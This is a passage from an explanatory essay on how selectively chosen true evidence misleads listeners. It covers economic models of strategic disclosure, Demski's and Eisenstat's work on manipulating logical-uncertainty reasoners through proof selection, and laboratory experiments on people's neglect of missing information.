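When both kinds of signal are equally accurate, the condition becomes φ² ≤ 1 − φ², which gives the same boundary of 0.707. The two companies' possible shares are then symmetric around 50%, so they overlap only if a failing company can reach 50%. The naive listener's belief also starts moving away from the truth at that point.

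The boundaries can differ when the signals are less symmetric. If 43% of a sound company's signals and 10% of a failing company's are good, both can still send matching reports in which about 19% of the signals are good. But the failing company can't convince a naive listener that it is sound, because 19% is too close to what the listener expects from a failing company.

At φ = 0.6, a sound company can produce from 36% to 84% good reports, and a failing one from 16% to 64%. Their shares can match if, for example, the sound company publishes one of its two signals at random and the failing company chooses which signals to publish so that it produces the same share of good reports.

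| How a good report comes about | Sound company | Failing company |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals are good | 36% of rounds | 16% of rounds |
| The company publishes the good signal from a mixed pair | 24% | 44% |
| Total | 60% | 60% |

An aware listener knows that a failing company would publish good reports as often as a sound one, so they give each report a likelihood ratio of 1. If they start at 50%, they stay there. The naive listener sees the same true reports but wrongly thinks a failing company would publish a good one only 40% of the time. They multiply the odds that the company is sound by 1.5 after each report, and over an endless series of reports they become certain of it.

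A sound company gains nothing by publishing more good signals than expected, because a listener who thinks the reports are uninformative will ignore them. The company also cannot show both signals from a round. In Gao's model, where speakers may show all their data, a listener who knows how much data there is learns the truth. But here the listener may still learn nothing, despite knowing that there are exactly two signals each round.

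### Raising the belief before freezing it

In Bird and Frug's main example, a company wants a credit rating agency to rate it investment-grade in as many rounds as possible. The agency does so whenever it is confident enough that the company is sound. The company can publish good signals whenever possible until the agency is confident enough, and then switch to uninformative reports. After that, the agency never learns anything that would make it withdraw the rating.

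This works better than full disclosure, but the company can do slightly better. Suppose the agency is initially 30% sure that the company is sound and, like the judge in the prosecutor example, must be at least 50% sure to give its rating. Four good reports in a row raise its belief to 56%. The extra 6 percentage points are wasted because, under Bayes-plausibility, a higher belief when the agency gives the rating means that it gives the rating less often.

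To reach exactly 50%, a sound company sometimes has to publish a bad signal when it has a good one. This makes the next good report slightly weaker evidence. The company will do this only if publishing the good signal has a drawback, so in Bird and Frug's construction the good report leads to a period of uninformative reports during which the agency keeps refusing the rating. The period is just long enough to make the company indifferent between publishing the two signals.

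Companies that repeat this can get as close as they like to the prosecutor's limit of 60% without committing to anything in advance. All sound companies eventually get the rating, and so do nearly 43% of failing ones. The method doesn't work if the agency's initial belief is within one good report of the threshold, here between about 43% and 50%, because that leaves no room for the costly delay.

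The ceiling on false certainty still applies. The 43% is the most it allows when an agency starts out 30% confident in a company and must reach 50% to give it the rating. If the agency required 99%, fewer than one failing company in 230 could get the rating.

### A speaker who starts out knowing nothing

Unlike the company, which knew whether it was sound, the speaker in Bird and Frug's second example has to find out the truth while hiding it. A politician wants to know which of two reforms, Green or Blue, is the right one, and will enact a reform once sure enough. A bureaucrat who would have to carry it out prefers no reform at all. Each round, the bureaucrat sees two signals, each right 60% of the time, and must show the politician one of them. At the start, the politician and the bureaucrat both think Green and Blue are equally likely to be the right reform.

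The bureaucrat can't avoid revealing some information in the first round. If Green is right, both signals are green 36% of the time, against 16% if Blue is right. Mixed pairs occur 48% of the time either way, and the bureaucrat, who doesn't know the answer, can't treat them differently depending on which is right. A green report is therefore 20 percentage points more likely if Green is right, whatever the bureaucrat does.

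The bureaucrat can, however, use the signals the politician never sees. The simplest plan is to show one signal from each pair at random for a while and remember the other. Once the hidden signals are informative enough, the bureaucrat can show the signal in each mixed pair that contradicts the hidden signals. Reports from mixed pairs then tend to support the wrong reform, which offsets the 20 points from the matching pairs.

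The two effects can cancel only if the hidden signals point to the right reform at least 70.8% of the time. The majority of five signals is right 68.3% of the time, which is too low, but the majority of seven is right 71.0% of the time. The bureaucrat can therefore make every report after the seventh round uninformative, whichever seven signals the politician has seen. If each signal were right 65% of the time, the same plan would take eleven rounds.

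The politician's belief in Green then stays forever at one of eight values between 0.055 and 0.945, so a politician who needs to be 95% sure will never enact a reform. Bird and Frug say that a more complicated strategy can also prevent reform by a politician who needs to be only a little over 92.5% sure.

The politician ends up leaning towards the wrong reform about 29% of the time, because that is how often most of the seven published signals are wrong. All seven are wrong only about once in 610 cases, so the politician is rarely very confident of a falsehood.

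Bird and Frug prove that an initially uninformed speaker can eventually stop all learning if and only if the "keeping in the dark" condition holds by some margin. The condition fails at φ = 0.8, so the politician will learn the truth whatever the bureaucrat does.

### When the listener must learn the truth

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of reporting. In each state of the world, the reporting rules limit the long-run frequencies of reports that the speaker can produce. By Bird and Frug's "manipulation-proof law of large numbers", an aware listener eventually learns the truth if the frequencies achievable in different states never overlap. At φ = 0.8, a failing company can publish between 4% and 36% good signals, and a sound one between 64% and 96%. However often the company changes its strategy, its average will still settle within the range for its true condition.

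If the ranges overlap at more than a single point, a speaker who knows the truth can produce almost any distribution of beliefs that Bayes-plausibility allows. At φ = 0.6, the speaker can use two frequencies in the overlap, say 45% and 55% good reports, as two different messages. Suppose that 30% of companies are sound. Sound companies always aim for 55%, while failing companies aim for 55% with probability 3/7 and for 45% otherwise. A listener who eventually sees 55% good reports will be 50% sure that the company is sound, and one who sees 45% will know that it is failing. This reproduces the prosecutor's scheme using only weak signals. The theorem shows that such plans are possible, but not every speaker would want to keep to them.

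With more than two states, the speaker may be able to hide some differences and not others. Bird and Frug add a medium state to a low state with 20% good signals and a high state with 80%. The speaker can never make low look like high, but if medium gives 50% good signals, the speaker can make it look like either. Suppose medium has a prior probability of 90%, and low and high have 5% each. The speaker can withhold signals so that the listener always rules out either low or high but still gives medium a 90% chance. When the true state is low, the listener gives low only a 10% chance, no matter how many rounds pass.

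Speakers who summarise data can hide the truth in a similar way by removing outliers. In another of Bird and Frug's examples, the speaker draws three numbers each round, each −2, 0 or 2, drops one and reports the average of the other two. Suppose that in the positive state a 2 comes up 47% of the time and a −2 comes up 19% of the time, with these figures reversed in the negative state. The speaker can then make the reports average zero in both states. A listener who looks only at that average will learn nothing, but one who tracks how often each report appears will still find the truth. If the figures are 44% and 22%, the speaker can make each report as common in one state as in the other, so tracking the frequencies no longer helps.

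### When the listener has another source

A listener who knows that the speaker is withholding evidence, but can't tell what the truth is, can still learn from evidence the speaker doesn't control. If they also receive one random signal of their own each round, and it is right 60% of the time, they will gain ten bits of evidence for the truth in about 85 rounds on average.

A naive listener's own signals may not be enough to correct them. The signals move them 0.12 bits a round towards the truth, but the company's reports move them 0.16 bits the other way, so they still become certain of the falsehood, in about 210 rounds instead of 61. The signals would outweigh the reports only if φ were above about 0.618.

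Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2022), in *Learning from Shared News*, find that listeners can be misled even when they know which of their friends pass on only the news that supports one side. In their model, people receive news directly and also hear it from friends. They underestimate how often the selective friends have news, so they too readily take those friends' silence to mean that there was nothing to report.

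These listeners still learn the truth if the news is accurate enough. Below a certain accuracy, they become certain of whatever most of their one-sided friends favour, whether or not it is true. Suppose a listener has one such friend, and both receive news equally often. If the listener ignores the friend's silences completely, the threshold is 67% accuracy. If the friend has news 80% of the time and the listener thinks the figure is 50%, the threshold falls to about 58%. Even if the listener only slightly underestimates how often the friend has news, there is still some range of accuracy in which the listener can become certain of a falsehood.

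In this model, a listener who understands exactly how friends select the news they share always learns the truth. Listeners who misunderstand it never improve with time, because they assign zero probability to the true rate at which their friends receive news. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold if listeners can learn that rate.

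## Misleading a reasoner by the choice of proofs

Real reasoners, unlike the naive and aware listeners considered so far, can't instantly work out everything that follows from what they know. By choosing which theorems to prove, and in what order, a speaker can therefore make a listener nearly certain that a true statement is false, even though every theorem follows from axioms the listener already accepts.

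### Uncertainty about what follows from the axioms

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer running a known program. Someone might be unsure of its output because they haven't seen the input, which could depend on a coin toss. Or they might know the input and the program but not have done the calculation, such as finding the 87,653rd digit of π. The second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, and thinking can reduce it without any new observation.

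Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of that sum, while someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give 7 a probability of 10%.

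Selected proofs can mislead this second person much as selected coin flips can. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. An unknown digit averages 4.5, so the first estimate is 90. Each proof of a digit replaces one 4.5 with the actual value, and after all twenty proofs the estimate is the true sum, 78.

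Now suppose a speaker proves only the digits that are 5 or higher. These nine digits add up to 60. A naive listener still counts 4.5 for each of the other eleven and reaches 109.5, which is further from the truth than the first estimate. A listener who knows the speaker's rule realises that the other digits are between 0 and 4, counts 2 for each, and reaches 82.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a reasoner should not be able to predict its own errors. A listener who knows the rule but still takes the proofs at face value breaks this principle. They could predict that about ten digits will qualify, averaging 7, and that their estimate will therefore rise to about 115. If they already expect this rise, they have no good reason to raise their estimate when they see the proofs.

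Omitting one argument can mislead a reasoner more than omitting many digits. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies reasoning that treats two facts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If consecutive numbers were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about 5,200 pairs below a million, and in infinitely many pairs overall. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A listener who reasons this way and hears about the density of primes but not about even numbers will give a probability of 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs, though one remark would correct the error.

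### Pushing a belief with irrelevant theorems

Some listeners give probabilities to mathematical statements and use Bayes' theorem to update on each proof they see. Abram Demski proved that a speaker who shows such listeners only true theorems can push their belief in many unsettled statements as far up or down as the speaker likes, and can reverse direction any number of times. Demski calls these listeners "trollable".

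The speaker does this with proofs of "x implies y", where x is the statement to be discredited. In formal logic, this means only that we don't have x true and y false, so the two need not be connected. Suppose the listener thinks x and y are unrelated and each 50% likely, and imagine 100 equally likely cases.

| Case | At the start | After a proof of "x implies y" | After a proof of y |
|---|---|---|---|
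| x and y both true | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| x true, y false | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| x false, y true | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both false | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Probability of x | 50% | 33% | 50% |

The proof removes the cases where x is true and y is false, and leaves all the cases where x is false. In general:

new odds of x = old odds of x × P(y given x)

If this probability is 1/2 each time, given everything proved so far, ten such proofs take x from even odds to 1 to 1,024.

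For example, the speaker could calculate distant digits of π, pick ten that are odd, and say of each one, "If x is true, this digit is odd." All ten statements are true, because the digits are odd whether or not x is true. A listener who hasn't calculated the digits gives each a 50% chance of being odd, and so gives x a probability of about 0.1% after hearing all ten statements. To raise the probability instead, the speaker could say, "If x is false, this digit is odd."

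The speaker has proved y but tells the listener only the weaker statement that x implies y. Hearing y itself would have left the listener at 50%, as the last column of the table shows. A person would probably wonder why the speaker brought up π, but the listener in the theorem considers only what the speaker has proved.

Sometimes this kind of update is reasonable. Demski mentions the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that a solid ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. The proof relies on the axiom of choice, and someone who finds the conclusion hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom. The listener can't easily tell a case like this from a speaker's trick, because in both they see a proof that x implies something improbable.

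### Why the speaker never runs out of theorems

The trick needs a theorem y that the listener thinks is at most 50% likely if x is true. Demski proves that such a theorem always exists if a program can calculate the listener's beliefs, those beliefs obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and the listener gives every theorem a probability above zero.

Logicians have shown that no program can sort the statements of arithmetic into two piles, with every provable statement in one and every refutable statement in the other, even if the rest may go in either pile. Suppose that, assuming x, the listener gave every provable statement a probability above 50% and every refutable statement 50% or less. A program could then sort the statements by calculating those probabilities, which is impossible. So the listener must either give some theorem 50% or less, or give some refutable statement more than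 50%. In the second case, its negation is a theorem to which the listener gives less than 50%. Either way, the speaker has a suitable y.

After the update, the listener still meets the same conditions, so the speaker can repeat the trick. If x can be neither proved nor refuted, the speaker can raise and lower the listener's belief in it forever. If x is provable, then until someone proves it, the speaker can still make the listener almost certain that it is false.

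Demski sketches an argument that learning to predict the speaker doesn't protect a listener, even against a simple speaker who goes through every theorem of arithmetic in turn and announces that x implies it. A listener who gets better at predicting the theorems will give each one a higher probability in advance, so each announcement lowers the odds of x by less. But these small reductions can add up. If successive announcements multiply the odds by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the odds fall to a thousandth of their starting value after 999 theorems, whereas with 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, they never fall below half of it.

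The listener would need to improve as quickly as in the second series, and no computable listener can. The product of all the factors is the probability, assuming x, that every theorem is true. If that probability were above zero, a program that assigned truth values at random according to the listener's beliefs would have some chance of settling every statement of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms. Logicians have proved that this is impossible too.

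The same fact explains why the ceiling on false certainty does not protect this listener. The ceiling holds only if the listener initially gives the truth a probability above zero. This listener does so for each theorem, but gives the complete list of theorems a probability of zero.

The speaker's announcements have no effect if the listener has already proved the theorems. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the listener has to look for proofs in some order, and a bad order could mislead them even without a speaker. Demski regards this as the main worry and treats the manipulative speaker as an illustration of it.

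### Eisenstat's limit on each belief

Someone suggested to Demski that the trouble came from ignoring how the proofs were chosen. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes a way for a listener to take this into account, found by Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat's listener has a prior over the whole sequence of statements they will hear, and updates on which statement came next, much as a Monty Hall contestant should update on which door the host opened.

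The prior starts with a fixed list that gives every possible statement some chance of being drawn. The listener imagines that each announcement is drawn at random from this list, and redrawn whenever it contradicts earlier announcements by simple logic. The probability of x is the chance that x will eventually be announced.

As long as x is undecided, it could be the next statement drawn. Its probability therefore can't fall below the chance of drawing x, or rise above 1 minus the chance of drawing "not x". If both chances are 1%, the listener's belief in x stays between 1% and 99% whatever the speaker proves.

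The proofs about digits of π still have some effect. Once the listener hears that x implies a certain digit is odd, drawing "that digit is even" would refute x, so each such announcement adds another way for x to turn out false. But the chances of all the possible draws add up to 1, so even if every other draw would refute x, the chance of drawing x first is still 1%. Demski's original listener has no such limit, because each new proof can halve the odds again.

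The speaker also can't make Eisenstat's listener swing back and forth about x forever. A finite number of statements hold most of the probability on the list, and the listener eventually hears every logical connection between them that the speaker will ever announce. A later proof can only link x to a statement with a tiny chance of being drawn before x or "not x", so it barely changes the listener's belief. The final belief depends only on which statements the speaker eventually announces, not on their order.

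For most statements, though, the limits are very loose. The chances on the list can total at most 100%, so at most 50 statements can have a 1% chance each if their negations do too. A statement with a one-in-a-billion chance on the list could fall to a probability of one in a billion, which is no protection in practice. As one reader pointed out, arithmetic contains endless families of similar statements, and it seems arbitrary to protect only a few of them.

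The listener also learns few general patterns. They take into account what each announcement logically implies, but always expect the next one to be a random draw from the same list. Even after a long run of announcements that all favour one side, they don't expect the next one to favour it too. This makes them naive in a sense, since they never learn how the speaker selects announcements. They are hard to manipulate because nothing the speaker says can change their picture of the speaker.

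In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel (2018) tried to make the prior more flexible. This version keeps a pool of small programs, each of which checks whether a list of statements follows some rule, such as that whatever a certain machine outputs is true. Programs drop out when the statements break their rules, and the remaining programs influence what the listener expects next. A listener could then come to trust a reliable source on statements too hard to check.

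Appel called the expected benefits "handwaving" and soon found a problem. A rule can come to reject both a statement and its negation. The listener may then be almost certain that a rule that has always held, even a rule of logic, will eventually fail.

### Trusting a speaker whose rule is known

In 2020, Demski argued that no listener can meet all four of these conditions: they give some probability to every efficiently computable rule the speaker might follow; they believe whatever the speaker says; they never give more than 50% probability to both a statement and its negation; and a program can calculate their beliefs.

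Demski offered the argument as a sketch. Suppose the speaker follows a simple procedure that lists every theorem of arithmetic. The listener initially gives some probability to the speaker using this procedure, and the procedure's predictions keep coming true. If that probability starts at one in a thousand and the alternatives give each announcement a 50% chance, ten announcements raise it to just over 50%.

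The listener now thinks it more likely than not that the speaker will eventually announce any given theorem. Because they believe what the speaker says, they must assign every theorem a probability above 50%. By the third condition, they must assign every refutable statement a probability below 50%. Their beliefs would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

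One reader objected that the listener could be confident that the speaker lists theorems but mistaken about which statements are theorems. The listener might think there is only a 1% chance that the speaker will announce a certain theorem, and a 99% chance that the speaker will announce its negation. Demski replied that a Bayesian who believes a rule must already believe its consequences. If the rule implies that a statement will be announced at step one billion, a listener who assigns the rule a probability above 50% must already assign that announcement a probability above 50%.

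The same reader thought the argument had little to do with filtered evidence, because the difficulty came from reasoning about everything an endless process will produce. This seems right, since the speaker in the argument eventually states every theorem. Demski replied that no single condition rules out a perfect model of the speaker, but agreed that the argument is better seen as a limit on how far Eisenstat's prior can be extended. The argument had come out of thinking about filtered evidence, and it is still a problem for a Bayesian who tries to learn a speaker's reporting rule.

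Garrabrant and colleagues' method, logical induction, avoids the contradiction by giving up strict Bayesian updating. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets these prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price eventually settles, whatever computable order the theorems arrive in. If the price of x kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents on each share. A speaker therefore can't push beliefs back and forth forever, as the speaker in Demski's theorem can. If x can be neither proved nor refuted, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1.

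A logical inductor can also learn to trust a source. If an efficient procedure lists one theorem a day, then after enough days the inductor gives each new theorem a high probability by the day it is listed, even when a proof would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas. Unlike the Bayesian in Demski's argument, the inductor doesn't have to believe all the later theorems at once, and its beliefs become fully consistent only in the limit.

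Demski wrote in 2018 that logical induction was still the gold standard for reasoning about logical uncertainty, though it was not exactly Bayesian. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that might be, so a speaker could still mislead it for a very long time.

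### The cost of modelling a speaker

Even when an exact correction for selection is possible, it may take too much work. If the speaker searched through a million theorems for the most misleading one, a listener who knows this may have to repeat the search to work out how likely that choice was. The speaker in Demski's theorem picks theorems by calculating the listener's beliefs, so an exact model of that speaker would have to include a model of the listener.

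*the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023), a reply to Demski's 2020 argument, claims that news readers face this problem in practice. It describes two hypothetical political camps, each with some reliable and some unreliable sources. A reader who believes one camp's account will find most of its sources credible and most of the other camp's not credible. Each source's reliability therefore affects how the reader should judge the others, and the essay concludes that forming a rational opinion is computationally intractable and sometimes impossible.

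The essay gives no proof, and one commenter asked for a precise statement of the problem. The difficulty depends on how the sources are connected. If their reports are independent once we know which camp is right, the reader can assess each source separately under the two possibilities and multiply the results. For 40 sources, this takes a few hundred steps, even though there are about a trillion possible combinations of reliable and unreliable sources. The calculation can become much harder if sources copy one another or the reader has to settle many connected questions together.

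The essay's author accepts that a reader can efficiently find a good approximation if no belief in the network has a probability too close to 0 or 1, but thinks that two incompatible worldviews make it hard to tell when to switch from one to the other. Another commenter pointed out that readers can often avoid the calculation by checking the text of a proposed law or court ruling themselves.

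## How people respond to one-sided truths

To correct for selection, a listener has to realise that facts may be missing, think about why, and work out how much weight the reported facts still deserve. In experiments, some people do all of this. Others take what they see at face value, even after the experimenter has explained exactly which facts will be missing. On average, responses fall between those of the naive and the aware listener.

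### Why listeners expect to hear everything relevant

Taking speakers at face value usually works. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation depends on people assuming that the speaker is cooperating. They expect the speaker to follow what Grice called maxims: give as much information as the conversation needs (quantity), say only true things (quality), keep to the point (relation) and be clear (manner).

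The maxims let people leave a great deal unsaid. If a host asks which guests can't eat nuts and hears "Anna", the host will serve nuts to everyone else. Nobody said the others could eat them, but a cooperative speaker would have mentioned anyone who couldn't. In unravelling, by contrast, a wary buyer treats a seller's silence as bad news. Each inference suits a different kind of speaker, and a buyer who expects a seller to mention every problem, as a friend would, will be misled.

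Grice noted that speakers who quietly break a maxim are "liable to mislead", and the communication researcher Steven McCornack later built an account of deception on that remark. As a doctoral student in the late 1980s, he asked people what they would say in situations that had led others to lie. He expected to sort their answers into truths and lies, but the typical answer mixed true and false elements. His information manipulation theory of 1992 holds that speakers deceive by covertly breaking Grice's maxims, so that the listener still assumes they are keeping them. The car seller who mentions only the cold start respects the maxim of quality, because the start happened, but breaks the maxim of quantity.

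In a 2014 revision of the theory, McCornack and several co-authors argued that leaving out awkward information is the most common form of deception, and that listeners can hardly ever detect it unless they already know what is missing. In a 1975 study, Turner, Edgley and Olmstead had people record an important conversation and then review their own remarks. The speakers classed 61.5% of these remarks as less than completely honest, though this figure includes lies and exaggerations as well as half-truths and secrets.

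Critics objected in 1996 that McCornack's information manipulation theory described how speakers tamper with information but didn't explain how listeners reach the false conclusion. McCornack himself wrote a year later that it wasn't really a theory. Bayesian models help fill the gap the critics identified, because they specify what the listener infers from each statement and why.

### Credulous and vigilant listeners

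Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, model two kinds of listener. A credulous listener assumes that the speaker is trying to inform them, while a vigilant listener considers that the speaker may be trying to persuade them. In the paper's example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not.

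Suppose ten patients took the drug, and the number who improved is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten. The investigator can say that some, most or all of the patients improved, or that some, most or all didn't. A helpful investigator picks the true statement that narrows down the number most. If two patients improved, she would say "most didn't improve". She would say "some improved" only if exactly five did, so the credulous listener, who assumes she is being helpful, hears "some improved" and concludes that the drug helped half the patients.

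An investigator who wants to promote the drug picks the most flattering true statement, which is "some improved" for any number from one to five. A listener who is sure of this motive would expect three improved patients on average, while a credulous listener would expect five. If the true number is two, the suspicious listener is off by one patient and the credulous one by three. But if the investigator was being helpful and the true number is five, the credulous listener is exactly right and the suspicious one underestimates the drug.

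Fang and colleagues find the same trade-off in their model. Credulous listeners learn quickly from helpful speakers but are easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners learn more slowly but recover the truth more accurately, even from a speaker who only wants to persuade, because they consider what else the speaker could have said. For example, if such a speaker says "some improved," a vigilant listener can infer that most did not, since the speaker would otherwise have said "most."

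A naive listener doesn't realize that the speaker chose the facts for their content, while a credulous listener realizes this but expects the speaker to have chosen helpfully. Both make the same mistake with a selective speaker, because neither looks for the facts that the speaker would rather hide.

### Knowing that you have heard only one side

People can know that they have heard only one side and still lean towards it. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for talking to employees on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest.

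All the students read a neutral account of each case. One group then read both sides' arguments every time. The others read only one side's arguments in four of the cases, and no arguments in the other two. Everyone estimated how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, voted for the plaintiff. For every case, the instructions reminded the one-sided readers that the jurors had seen more than they had.

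Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments expected an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's expected 9.5, and those who read both expected 11.3. The arguments were easy to predict and added no facts to the neutral account, so a reader aware that they had seen only one side should have given nearly the same estimate whichever side it was. The 2.8-vote gap between the one-sided groups is roughly how much the students failed to correct for the missing arguments.

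The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident than those who had read both sides. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both. The one-sided readers should have given wider ranges, because they also had to guess at the missing arguments. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people's confidence depends mainly on how well the information they have fits together, and one side's case usually fits together better than two conflicting ones. Over the six cases, the students with partial information became more confident, while those who read both sides became less so.

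Spoken arguments had a larger effect. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors playing lawyers speak for nearly four minutes each. The gap between those who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer and those who saw only the defendant's grew to almost five votes out of 20. In the written cases, reading only one side biased students most when other students had rated both sides' arguments as about equally persuasive.

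In a further experiment with 149 participants, some students were asked, before giving their estimates, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the bias among students who weren't asked probably came more from not thinking about the other side's arguments than from underrating them.

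These students had all the facts but were missing arguments. A listener who doesn't know the facts has a harder task, because they can't work out the other side's case just by thinking.

### Overlooking the numbers that aren't on the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested how people respond when facts are missing but nobody is trying to persuade them. Participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on that side of 100, adding others at random if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

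In one task, the first number was 150, so nearly everyone would have guessed "above 100". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two missing ones must be below 100, where the possible values average 70. The best estimate is therefore:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

The 74 participants with missing numbers estimated 119 on average. A control group of 38, who saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one, estimated 110 on average. The control group had no more information than the others, who could have worked out the 70s from the rule.

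Enke measures neglect of missing numbers on a scale where 0 is the aware listener's estimate and 1 is the estimate of someone who averages only the visible numbers. Participants with missing numbers averaged about 0.5 over eight tasks, but few consistently corrected halfway. Across three versions of the experiment, 53% of participants answered consistently enough to show a stable method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely.

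Feedback didn't help. Another 75 people did six practice tasks first, and after each pair they learned the true averages and what their estimates would have earned. They still neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else, possibly because the feedback didn't show them those numbers, so they could see that they were wrong but not why.

Most participants could do the arithmetic. When Enke asked what ten numbers would average if they were all above 100, or all below, almost 80% gave the right answer. Participants seem to have gone wrong because the missing numbers didn't come to mind. An on-screen hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, and the median from 0.5 to 0.1.

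Enke also tested whether people overlook missing numbers when chance determines which ones are missing. The computer showed four of eight numbers, chosen at random. The other four had an expected average of 100, so the best estimate was halfway between 100 and the average of the visible numbers. Many participants again averaged only the numbers they could see, and the pattern of neglect was similar.

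Harder sums made people more likely to forget what was missing. In two further versions, every number below 100 was a 70. The numbers above 100 were all 130 in one version and an awkward mixture, such as 104, 128 and 150, in the other. When the first number was above 100, every missing number had to be a 70, so the correction was equally easy in both. Yet neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the awkward numbers, even though participants spent longer on them. A speaker might therefore hide an omission more easily by giving plenty of detail about everything else.

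People sometimes account for selection when they know how a sample was chosen. In another laboratory experiment, people who knew the exact selection rule showed no sign of ignoring it. When the rule was ambiguous, they treated the sample as random. They also became increasingly confident in their estimates, even when the evidence they had gathered clearly pointed to selection.

### When the sender wants to persuade

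Listeners have an obvious reason to be suspicious of a self-interested sender. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a simple game in which a sender can reveal private information or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

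Senders don't always judge their audience so well. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* compares senders who can reveal one attribute with senders who can reveal two. Those with two reveal more unfavourable information because they expect receivers to be suspicious of omissions, especially when they reveal only one of the two. But receivers are no more suspicious than when senders have only one attribute to reveal, because they don't connect a sender's decision to reveal one attribute with the decision to hide the other.

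Farina and colleagues compared silence with selection in one experiment, using their game with a red or yellow urn and lettered balls. They recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. The sender could show the receiver up to one ball in some versions and up to three in others. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

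Each student played 30 rounds with changing partners, and after every round both players saw the urn's colour, all the balls drawn, the message and the receiver's answer. Receivers could therefore see exactly what the sender had left out, which is more feedback than Enke gave.

Receivers understood the basic idea of selection. When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is correct because an A is 4.5 times as likely to come from the red urn. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, the average fell to 64%. But a sender with 50 balls has an A to show more than 99% of the time, whichever urn it is, so if all senders showed their best ball, the right answer would be very close to 50%.

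Real senders didn't always show their best ball, so a fairer benchmark for receivers is an aware listener who knows how these senders behaved. The table makes this comparison for the last 15 rounds. Its last two columns show how much the listener learned, again measured as a correlation with the urn's colour.

| Balls the sender may show | Balls drawn | Average overestimate of "red", in percentage points | Correlation for an aware listener | Correlation for the real receivers |
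|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 12.1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Receivers leaned too far towards red in every version. When the sender had more balls to choose from, receivers marked down messages of the same quality by only about two-thirds as much as they should have, or four-fifths when the sender picked three balls from ten. They learned least relative to an aware listener when the sender could pick three balls from 50.

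Receivers misjudged silence about as badly as selection. When the sender could have shown every ball but showed none, receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 to 15 percentage points. When the sender had more balls than the rules allowed them to show and showed as many as allowed, receivers overestimated it by 5 to 12 points. Selection did more harm overall because it was much more common. Senders with one or three balls held back about a third of what they could have shown, while senders with 10 or 50 nearly always showed as many as allowed and picked the most favorable ones.

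In many versions, receivers became more suspicious and senders more selective as the session went on. The overestimates in the table come from the second half of the session, so at least 15 rounds of detailed feedback had reduced them but not eliminated them.

### Senders who hold back

Some senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, gave up money to avoid misleading anyone. When the urn was red, they showed their best balls like everyone else. When it was yellow, they tended to avoid showing As and often showed their worst balls instead. In the version with three balls out of 50, 17% of senders behaved this way. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who almost always showed their best balls.

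Because of these senders, the messages carried more information than the theory predicts. An aware listener could have reached a correlation of 0.39 in that version, while the theory predicted 0.22. But their restraint also helped the senders who didn't hold back. If some people refuse to show As from a yellow urn, As become better evidence for a red one, so a sender who does show them from a yellow urn is more convincing.

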